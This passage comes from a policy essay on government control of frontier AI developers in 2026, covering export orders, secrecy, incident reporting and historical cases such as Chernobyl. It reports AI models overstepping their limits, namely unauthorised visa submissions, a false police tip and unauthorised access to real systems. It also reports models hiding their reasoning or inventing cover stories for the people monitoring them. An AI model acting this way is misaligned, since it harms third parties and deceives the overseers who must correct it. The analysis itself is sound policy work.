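Mistral, France's leading AI developer, is a useful comparison because France is not one of the two main rivals, yet the company still faces outside pressure from foreign competition. *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?* describes how Mistral lost ground to American and Chinese competitors because it lacked computing power and money. The company now markets itself largely as a way for Europeans to avoid depending on foreign AI.

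The French state has responded by supporting Mistral. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reports a deal that gives the armed forces and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission access to Mistral's models and services. The agreement runs for three years, according to Army Recognition, and the ministry's AI agency manages it. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, notes that the ministry favours Mistral's models over those of OpenAI and Anthropic. In June the government also announced €655 million in AI investment, though Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026) calls this tiny beside American spending.

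French officials are not known to have blocked a Mistral release or restricted its researchers' travel. Foreign investors have also been able to put large sums into the company. In September 2026, Mistral raised €3 billion in a round led by South Korea's Samsung, with American, Asian and Gulf investors, according to Boero (2026), *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?*. The Chinese government treated Manus very differently.

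So foreign competition can lead a government to support a developer without taking much control. But Mistral's case can't show whether rivalry or hacking ability matters more, because the company has fallen behind the leaders and French officials have had less reason to fear what its models can do. A frontier developer in a country outside the rivalry would be a better comparison, but there may not be one. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI, and that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. At that rate, the cost would be 8 to 43 times as high after three years, which few other countries could afford.

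### The measures and their explanations

The table rates how well each explanation fits the main measures. The ratings are judgements, and several explanations can fit the same measure.

| Measure | Outside pressure | Hacking ability | Domestic politics or party policy | Companies' own aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: travel approval and exit bans | Strong | Weak | Some | Weak |
| China: order to undo the Manus sale | Strong | Weak | Some | Weak |
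| China: proposed AI export controls | Some | Some | Some | Weak |
| China: inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot | Some | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| China: state investment in developers | Some | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| US: blacklisting of Anthropic | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| US: testing agreements in May | Some | Strong | Weak | Some |
| US: licence requirement for two Anthropic models | Some | Strong | Some | Weak |
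| US: limited release of GPT-5.6 | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| US: Accord on Super Intelligence | Weak | Some | Some | Strong |
| France: military agreement with Mistral | Some | Weak | Some | Strong |

Outside pressure is rated a strong cause only for the Manus order and the travel controls. In both cases the Chinese government was trying to keep technology or people from going to a foreign rival, so it is hard to imagine either measure taking the same form without such a rival. The role of outside pressure in state investment in Chinese developers is less clear. American limits on investment probably made state money more important, but Chinese officials were already using public funds to buy into private technology firms in the 2010s.

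The rating for the Anthropic licence requirement is the most debatable. Someone who thinks officials mainly feared Chinese hackers would rate outside pressure as strong. The GPT-5.6 request two weeks later is a reason to give more weight to the models' abilities, because officials treated similarly capable models from two companies in roughly the same way.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In the June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build superintelligence (chapter IV, "The Project").

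Aschenbrenner expected the leading labs to merge more or less "voluntarily", Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the labs might remain private in name and work with the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. The triggers he considered likely were a frightening demonstration of AI, such as a model hacking critical systems by itself, and the discovery that Chinese spies had penetrated the labs.

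Parts of Aschenbrenner's prediction have come true. AI models' hacking ability alarmed officials in 2026, and developers have signed military contracts and made voluntary agreements with the government. He also predicted that researchers would be closely monitored and less free to leave, and something like that has happened, but in China.

Aschenbrenner's central prediction has not come true so far. The American labs compete with one another, and Congress hasn't funded a joint project. He also hoped for a coalition of democracies, but the June letter to Anthropic cut off the citizens of American allies. In July 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) described American AI development as mostly private, with minimal oversight. Oversight has grown since then, but development is still private. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) was still calling for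 state ownership in late October.

Aschenbrenner expected the project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028, so it is too early to call his forecast wrong. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) questioned the assumptions behind his technical timeline, but that timeline has held up better than his predictions about government. The change could also be smaller than a merger. *Dawn of the “national security” tier of AI*, a forum post prompted by Mythos, predicts that the most capable models will go into a separate national security tier, with companies as the government's partners.

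Aschenbrenner expects rivalry and frightening new AI abilities to arrive together. If the project he predicts goes ahead, that would be evidence for both as causes, so it would not prove that rivalry was responsible.

### What evidence would settle the question

Internal documents would help most with the American measures. The Commerce Department says it evaluated the risks of Anthropic's models before it sent the June letter. The case for rivalry as the cause would be much stronger if that evaluation was mainly about China's armed forces, and weaker if it was mainly about criminals and the security of American networks. Earlier drafts of the letter could also show whether officials considered restricting American users and found they had no legal power to do so.

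For China, researchers could compare AI companies with firms in industries that foreign governments have left alone. In an invented example, 10 per cent of large AI companies had a state-appointed director in 2018 and 20 per cent in 2022. If the share reached 30 per cent in 2026, the steady rise would suggest that the chip controls made little difference. If it reached 45 per cent, 15 points above the earlier trend, while the other firms stayed on their earlier trend, outside pressure would be a likely reason for the difference.

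The American rule on foreign data centres offers another test from February 2027, when existing suppliers will need licences. Chinese developers that rent many chips abroad should lose more computing power than those that rely on domestic chips. If only the developers that rent abroad then accept new conditions from officials in return for computing power, that would be good evidence that restrictions increase state control. There would be few companies to compare, so the terms of each deal would matter more than the averages.

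The main alternative explanation is that a model's hacking ability leads governments to seek control, even without the rivalry between the United States and China. The best test would be a strong hacking model from a developer in France or South Korea. If that developer's government also demanded a say over who could use the model, hacking ability would be enough to explain the control.

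## Does closer state control make developers more careful or less?

In 2026 American officials pushed Anthropic to be both less careful and more careful. The Pentagon wanted the company to drop its last limits on military use of Claude, while the Commerce Department lifted its restriction on two newer models only after Anthropic added safeguards. So the effect of state control on safety depends partly on what officials want from a developer. Older state programmes suggest it also depends on whether outsiders can check the officials' judgement.

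### How secrecy can make a developer careless

An organisation's safety culture is its shared habits of raising, hearing and acting on warnings of danger. Secrecy makes these habits harder to keep. Outside researchers can't criticise tests they don't know about. An employee of a private company who talks to a reporter risks being fired and perhaps sued, while someone with a security clearance who reveals classified information can go to prison.

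An agency that wants a product may also be too quick to judge it safe. Emil Michael, who is building the government's incident-reporting system, works for the Pentagon, so a developer that reports a serious failure to him is reporting it to a department that buys AI models and has blacklisted Anthropic.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* lists the safeguards a government-run AI project would need against these problems. A secret programme has few of them unless someone deliberately builds them in. Under the proposal, staff would have a channel for dissent that had to resolve their complaints, not just record them, and a representative could speak for anyone who wanted to stay anonymous. Engineers as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to block the training of new models. Whistleblowers, who might otherwise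 have to show a "substantial and specific danger", would be protected if they reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

### What governments can add

Governments can also do things for safety that companies can't. A foreign intelligence service that stole a model could remove its safeguards. *Safety Features* cites RAND, an American research organisation, which found that developers may be unable to prevent such thefts without government help. Companies also can't easily test whether a model gives useful advice on nuclear weapons, because much of the information they would need is classified and held by governments.

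Secrecy doesn't always slow warnings down. In 1959 the US government set up a system called CRITIC for urgent intelligence. Within a year, the time it took such intelligence to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system could carry warnings about a dangerous model, but it would help only if the recipients were willing to act.

A government can also end a race between its own companies. Suppose two American developers would each like three more months to test a model, but each expects to lose customers if it waits alone. A rule that makes both wait would let them do the testing without losing customers to each other. But it wouldn't stop a Chinese developer from releasing a model in the meantime, so officials who worry a lot about China may be unwilling to impose it.

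### Sanctions and industrial accidents

*Do sanctions spell disaster?* (2020), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, comes closest to connecting outside pressure with safety. It argues that sanctions work like a recession and affect accidents in two opposite ways. Factories produce less, so there are fewer opportunities for accidents. But companies also earn less and spend less on safety, so the accidents that do happen can be worse.

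The article therefore looks at accident damage as well as the risk of an accident. In an invented example, a country has ten industrial accidents a year that cost $1 million each, but under sanctions it has eight that cost $1.5 million each. Accidents have fallen by a fifth, while the damage has risen by a fifth, from $10 million to $12 million.

According to the article, damage rises only in countries that are not democracies. In democracies, voters can remove politicians who neglect safety, so governments have more reason to enforce the rules when companies try to save money. This supports state control only when the officials who enforce safety rules on companies answer to the public.

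Governments that don't face elections can more easily hide accidents, so the comparison may undercount damage in those countries. Countries under sanctions are also often at war or in an economic crisis, and either could make factories more dangerous even without sanctions.

Industrial accidents are also an imperfect guide to AI. People notice when a chemical plant explodes, but a developer may take months to find out that its model did something harmful. A factory running at half capacity is less likely to have an accident, whereas a developer that loses half its chips might keep its products running and cut back on testing. Chemical accidents mostly hurt people nearby, who can often vote against the officials responsible, but an AI system can do damage in another country. Standards for a safe frontier model are also less settled than those for a safe boiler.

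If the article's reasoning carries over, it applies best to Chinese developers, who face foreign restrictions and work under a government that voters can't remove. It is not known whether the chip controls have led any of them to spend less on safety.

### Chernobyl

Soviet nuclear designers knew about dangerous flaws in the Chernobyl type of reactor years before one exploded on 26 April 1986. After fuel was damaged in a reactor of the same type at the Leningrad plant in 1975, officials did not tell staff at other plants what had really gone wrong. The control rods had graphite sections at their lower ends, so lowering them from an almost fully raised position to shut the reactor down could briefly increase its power. Engineers saw this happen in 1983 at a new reactor in Ignalina, Lithuania. The design organisation informed other plants, but nobody put the necessary precautions into the operators'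 instructions, according to a 1992 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group. The operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button without knowing that it could increase the reactor's power.

Secrecy was one of several causes. The operators had let the power fall very low before a delayed test and had switched off some protective systems. The designers had put off changes that they knew the reactor needed.

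Warnings can also fail to reach operators in an open and privately owned industry. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged colleagues to warn the company's other customers. The company had not warned them by March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake and part of the reactor core melted.

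The bigger difference between the two countries was how openly they explained their accidents afterwards. A presidential commission told Americans about the ignored warnings within seven months of Three Mile Island. In its 1986 account of Chernobyl, the Soviet government put most of the blame on the operators, and foreign experts didn't learn how much the reactor's design had contributed until years later.

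### Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet weapons programme who later moved to the United States, gave a second-hand account of how the leak happened. A worker had taken out a clogged air filter and left a note, but the supervisor did not copy the note into the logbook, and the next shift started the machinery without a filter. If this is right, secrecy did not cause the leak, since the same mistake could happen in any badly run factory. But secrecy probably made the leak deadlier, because local doctors needed more than a week to identify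 the disease, and anthrax is much easier to treat early.

The Soviet military had an unusually strong reason to lie, because the laboratory's work broke the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons. An AI developer that works with its government would normally have less to hide. Still, an accident in a secret AI project could also harm people who don't know what is happening to them.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

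In the United States, a 1954 law made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting commercial nuclear power and regulating its safety. In the mid-1960s, scientists updated an earlier estimate of how bad a reactor accident could be. The new estimate was worse because reactors had become larger, and the Commission kept it from the public until 1973. In 1971, small-scale tests raised doubts about the emergency cooling systems that were supposed to prevent a meltdown. Public hearings in 1972 and 1973 revealed that some of the government's own experts shared these doubts.

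In 1974 Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission and gave the regulation of nuclear power to a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). No commercial plant had a disaster under the old Commission, so this case is mainly evidence that officials with two conflicting jobs withhold awkward findings. The split didn't fix everything. The Three Mile Island accident happened about four years after the NRC began work, and the presidential commission that investigated it found that some of the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power had survived at the NRC.

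Critics of the Commission had advantages that Soviet critics lacked, including public hearings, a free press and eventually Congress. A democracy with a classified AI project would still hold elections, but voters and legislators would lose most of the information they need to judge the project.

These three programmes are well known because of what went wrong with them, so they make state control look worse than a random sample would. The US Navy has run nuclear reactors on ships since 1955 and has never reported a reactor accident, even though much of the work is secret. A single office oversees each reactor's design, crew training and operation until the reactor is retired, so engineers can't easily pass a flaw on to someone else. Secret state programmes are not always careless, but a secret AI project would need something like the Navy's discipline to make up for the lack of outside critics.

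### Anthropic's promise to pause

Competition can also make private developers less careful, even without state control. In 2023 Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

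Anthropic dropped this promise on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider it did so because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

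The Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum over military use on the same day, but this is probably a coincidence. The ultimatum concerned what customers could do with Claude, not when Anthropic should stop training. A company is also unlikely to rewrite its main safety policy in a day.

The new version removed some safeguards, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has sections on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since temporarily stopped some training and some cybersecurity tests, and that OpenAI had also paused some work over safety concerns. But both companies were responding to particular problems, and each chose when to resume. Anthropic published three more versions of the policy by 26 May, which shows how easily a developer can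 rewrite a voluntary commitment.

Similar erosion has reportedly occurred at OpenAI. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had dismantled its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models had become too dangerous. Bilge (2026) writes in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* that this came just after OpenAI had said it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest danger rating in its own framework. Bilge works for ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Others at OpenAI may have taken over the team's assessments.

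The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. The dropped promise is consistent with this claim, though the claim is also convenient for executives. Anthropic's strongest competitors are American, so a federal rule that applied to all of them could remove much of the pressure it described. This is probably the best argument that state control could make developers more careful, but it supports a rule that applies to everyone, and American officials have mostly dealt with one company at a time.

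### Reporting incidents

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic. The company had promised only to notify the US government if a model needed protection above the company's second level. Within a year, incident reporting had become a main concern of President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force.

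The Force's first case began with a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load. The model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. During another test in July, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and informed the department and the police in early October. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that the police criticised the delay of roughly two months.

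On 9 October the leaders of the Force announced that all AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the damage, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, point out that the announcement did not make clear what would happen to a company that did not comply. A week later, federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents.

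NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) at least defines what developers should look for. A "control incident" happens when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The visa applications seem to fit this definition. A model that misbehaves because a hacker tricked it does not count, since someone instructed it. The agencies also want to hear about near-misses, which can reveal a weakness before it does harm.

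So far, the government has not had to compel Anthropic to disclose anything. Anthropic found these incidents itself and reported them before the Force issued its demand. A stronger system would not depend on this kind of cooperation. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes that developers make a documented case that a model doesn't threaten national security before they deploy it. They would then have to report any event that weakened the case within 24 hours of discovering it. A government agency could investigate and order developers to improve their security.

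Stricter rules could also make companies less frank. Hoefer warns that prosecutors and opponents in court can learn from a detailed report what a company knew and when, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the report vague. American aviation deals with this by keeping the collection of reports separate from punishment. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. The Force has instead given the job of collecting reports to Michael, who has threatened uncooperative developers with export controls.

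Outsiders without state power have also helped to uncover incidents. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, but it missed a batch of records. It found that batch in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation investigating the incidents. SecurityWeek reports that the batch contained a fourth case, from January.

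Publicity also helped. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, describe a security test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 that compromised another AI company's systems. Other developers then checked their own records and found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. If OpenAI had told only a security agency that kept the report secret, the other developers might not have checked.

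Government testers have also had incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off the model's safeguards against hacking. It reported the incident publicly, so a state body can be open about its mistakes if its government lets it.

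### Staff who fear their own models

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of both companies no longer think their companies' most powerful unreleased models are safe to release. More than two dozen people who knew about the internal debates told Mills that the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or made up a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders believe these problems can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

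Employees with direct knowledge of the risks also told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones, so the article can't show how common these fears are. But it supports both sides of the argument about state control. If executives are ignoring their own researchers, an outside authority with the power to stop them could make the companies safer. Yet the public knows about these fears only because employees talked, and far fewer would if the models were classified and each conversation could lead to prosecution.

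Under one proposal in the article, companies would keep their best models to themselves and sell only limited products based on them. That would reduce the danger from criminals but leave outsiders with less to test. As Anthropic pointed out, it would not make the models safe, since they could still do harm inside the company or escape from a test.

### The argument over public ownership

Some people think the developers are too dangerous to leave in private hands. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) calls for the US government to seize them without compensation. Ackerman says the companies' own researchers talk calmly about a real chance of human extinction, and argues that a few untrustworthy owners should not decide what risks everyone else takes.

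Ackerman also attacks a bill drafted by Anthropic. Ackerman says that under the bill, regulators would block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Ackerman treats these thresholds as permission to do anything less harmful. This is unfair because a threshold for blocking a model in advance doesn't protect a company from lawsuits or criminal charges over smaller harms.

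Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies. But in February, Hegseth threatened to use the same law to make Anthropic supply Claude without its safety limits. Ackerman wants the public to control AI, but the president and the Pentagon would have a large say in how the government used the companies.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, opposes both full nationalisation and smaller government stakes. He argues that markets reveal which ideas work, and that if the government part-owned developers, officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He would deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. His argument is mainly about innovation, so it is less convincing on safety, where people who fear the new models think developers are already moving too fast. His point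 about favouritism is stronger, because a government that owned shares in one developer would have a reason to go easy on it and be strict with its competitors.

Both left and right are split over public ownership of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large ones, and Trump has hinted at support for government stakes. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks called Sanders' plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) also rejects nationalisation, on the grounds that AI's purpose is to cheapen labour and that a new owner would not change this.

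Schneier and Sanders (2026) come closest to a safety argument for public ownership in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They point out that both companies' founders set out to protect the world from reckless corporate AI, but that market incentives then changed the companies. Anthropic's dropped promise is a good example.

Public ownership would weaken those incentives but could create similar ones for the government. Suppose the government owned half of a developer, and a six-month delay for safety testing would cost the company $2 billion in profit. The government would lose $1 billion by insisting on the delay. The Atomic Energy Commission found it hard to be strict with an industry it wanted to succeed, even though it didn't own the commercial reactors it licensed. A publicly owned developer would therefore need a separate regulator that gained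 nothing from the developer's success and had the legal power to stop its work, even if the president wanted the work to continue.

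## What can the public still find out?

Outsiders learned about many of the 2026 restrictions on AI developers only from leaks, lawsuits or the companies themselves. Secrecy can leave dangerous faults uncorrected, as it did in the Soviet nuclear industry, but publishing everything would sometimes help attackers, so it matters which facts are secret.

| | Public in 2025 | Public in December 2026 |
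|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | Test results for most major releases, some late or missing | Much the same for released models, but little about unreleased models that officials have reviewed |
| How people tested it | Developers' own descriptions and some outside results | The same, but not how the US government decides which models to review |
| What the government asked for | The 2023 voluntary commitments, but not the military contracts | Some requests, mostly through companies and unnamed sources, and redacted military contracts |
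| What the developer agreed to | Companies' safety policies and public pledges | Policies, pledges and an outline of the September accord, but not the terms of pre-release review |

Even in 2025 the public record had gaps. Developers normally publish a system card with a major model, describing its abilities, risks and testing. But OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without one, arguing that it was not a frontier model, and xAI did not publish a card for Grok 4 until weeks after its release. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models that summer and published their findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The US government had published the full text of the safety commitments it obtained from seven companies in 2023, but it did not publish its 2025 military contracts, which The Intercept later obtained through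 a lawsuit.

### The unpublished review framework

The voluntary framework for reviewing American models before release is a seven-page document dated 31 July 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that on 3 August the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies discussed the framework at the White House and agreed to it.

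Some of the framework's contents leaked. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said it did not clearly define either condition. Trump's June order had already let officials classify the tests for deciding which models to cover, and left that decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency.

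Models that anyone can download appear to be exempt from review, which may help companies that are trying to catch up. But smaller and open-source developers fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models, and some don't know whether they could submit a model. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Companies that attended the briefing can plan their tests around what they heard, while the others have to guess.

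In a letter to Trump on 9 September, 28 organisations asked him to publish the framework. They included Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that favours lighter regulation; Public Citizen, a left-leaning consumer group; and ARI (2026), which posted the letter online. They accepted that officials might have good reasons to withhold parts of the text, but wanted to see its standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

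Officials might want to hide the exact score at which a model counts as dangerous, since a developer could adjust a model to fall just below it. But a foreign spy would gain very little from knowing how long a review lasts, who decides and how a company can contest the decision, so it seems reasonable to make those details public.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued for it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the White House science office released 132 pages with nearly everything in them blacked out, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to a few items, including the framework itself, its legal basis and the list of "trusted partners". On 30 October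 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

The government cited three exemptions for the framework itself, covering classified information, information that another law protects, and internal deliberations. The first suggests that at least part of the text is classified. The third is an odd one to cite for a finished document that officials had already discussed with companies.

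Even successful requests can take too long to be useful. Simple requests to the Department of Education took an average of 171 days, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. If a request about a new model took that long, the developer might have replaced the model before the answer arrived.

Officials may also have blocked models in secret. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported on 6 December that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. The article doesn't name the models or give the reasons. If it is right, officials have changed more releases than the two known from June, and outsiders can't judge whether those other decisions were justified.

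### How the June order became public

The Commerce Department did not publish its June order restricting two Anthropic models. The public learned of it when Anthropic announced that it was switching the models off, and an American official then confirmed that the department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Three days after the order, Reuters reported the official reason for it from a copy it had seen, in a story carried by the Miami Herald (2026). Three days after that, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) questioned the department in a letter about its new use of export law.

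Congress and the press could respond this quickly only because Anthropic spoke up. It had little choice, since its customers would have noticed the models were gone. A developer that gets a request about unreleased work doesn't have to explain it to customers. When developers paused some of their cryptography research in autumn 2026, the public found out weeks later, from unnamed sources.

### The Pentagon's renamed AI office

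The Pentagon has become less open about who runs its AI work. In November 2026 it renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office, which supplies AI tools to the armed forces, the Super Intelligence Office. The office's redesigned website names only two officials, fewer than earlier versions did (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). Spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software for command and intelligence. A former Pentagon official and others told Vincent that Congress, suppliers and the troops who depend on such tools need to know who is accountable for those tools.

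This may be disorder rather than deliberate secrecy. An unnamed source told Vincent that Maven's director had left the post and that several other senior jobs were vacant. Names and organisation charts also reveal little about whether the military uses AI safely, and records of actual use would reveal more. The War Horse, a nonprofit news organisation, is suing for records of how senior military officials use generative AI, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026).

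### Cryptography

The argument for secrecy is strongest in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. Publishing a way to break a cipher that banks still use also gives criminals the method, and replacing the cipher can take years.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not disclose which algorithms were affected, how they found the weaknesses, or exactly when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers.

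Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them did little harm. The December findings concern cryptography that is in use, which is a good reason to treat them differently.

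Outsiders can't check the December findings. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. A method that only speeds up an attack is harder to verify. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to make sure that it proves the right statement.

Official warnings were also hard to interpret. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, while a statement by three agencies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be true if the weaknesses mainly endanger secrets that must be kept for many years, but the public cannot tell whether that is the case.

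Most organisations can protect themselves without knowing more, because moving to the post-quantum standards works whichever older algorithm is weak. Bitcoin's owners are worse off because they can't switch standards on their own and don't know whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures.

The government reportedly asked companies to pause research as well as keep quiet. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused work on AI-powered cryptography at the NSA's request, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). VandeHei was less sure that all three had complied. The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work in this field and let the agency see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding.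 Requiring clearances would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control strong encryption.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the 2012 Turing Award, supports careful disclosure when a finding threatens systems in use, but argues against slowing the research itself, because nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few labs (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has an interest in public trust in cryptography, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

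A rough calculation supports Goldwasser. One of Reuters' sources said that some estimates put Chinese models 90 days behind American ones, and that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause. If Chinese researchers kept working, they could have closed about two-thirds of that gap in this field. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, which could be as late as 200 days after their announcement. Chinese researchers could well find the same weaknesses before then. But the 90-day estimate is for models in general, and a team with an equally good model might still miss a particular weakness.

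The best argument for a pause is that it could limit theft. According to VandeHei, American intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, and developers would produce fewer results to steal during a pause. The risk of theft would justify a short pause while the developers improve their security, but an open-ended one would give defenders less warning of other weaknesses.

OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to decide how such sensitive work proceeds and who sees the results. But OpenAI and Anthropic cited Goldwasser's warning about slowing research in their joint statement, so they may be less comfortable with the pause than Altman's remark suggests. Announcing the pause in October might have shown rivals where to look. After the NSA's public warning on 2 December, there was much less reason to keep the pause secret.

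### Disclosure laws, investors and outside testers

State laws can make companies publish more. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of the catastrophic risks they assessed. They must also describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A false statement about such risks can lead to a fine of up to $1 million. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2027. It has similar publishing rules and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents to the state.

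SB 53 has important gaps. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it can miss a very capable model that needed less computing power. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, but the public can't request the reports and will get only anonymised summaries, beginning in 2027. The law also doesn't require a company to reveal what the federal government asked it to do.

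State laws face federal opposition too. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI rules the administration considers burdensome, or penalising states that have them. The law firm DWT (2025) expected states to challenge any concrete steps taken under the order. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but Congress could override them. If it did so without adding its own publishing rules, the public would lose its main legal right to information about safety tests.

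The public could learn of some government demands through securities law, because publicly traded companies have to disclose anything important to investors. An order that took a developer's best products off the market for 18 days would probably be important enough, but a pause in one field of research might not. American rules also let companies leave out classified information.

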